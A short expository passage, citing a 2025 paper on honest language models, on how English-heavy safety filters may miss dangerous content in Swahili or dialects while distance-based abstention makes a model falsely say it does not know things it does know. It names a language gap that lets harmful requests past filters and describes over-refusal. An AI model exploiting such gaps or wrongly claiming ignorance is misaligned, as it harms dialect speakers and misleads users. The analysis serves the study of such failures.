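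*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) notes that a model can abstain for safety reasons as well as for lack of knowledge. A safety filter flags content that resembles known dangers. If its training examples are mostly in English, it may miss the same content in Swahili or in a dialect. A distance threshold makes a model abstain when a question is unlike its training examples, so the same gap in the examples would lead to more refusals. A system that uses both could therefore let through more dangerous requests from dialect speakers while more often telling them it doesn't know things that it does know.
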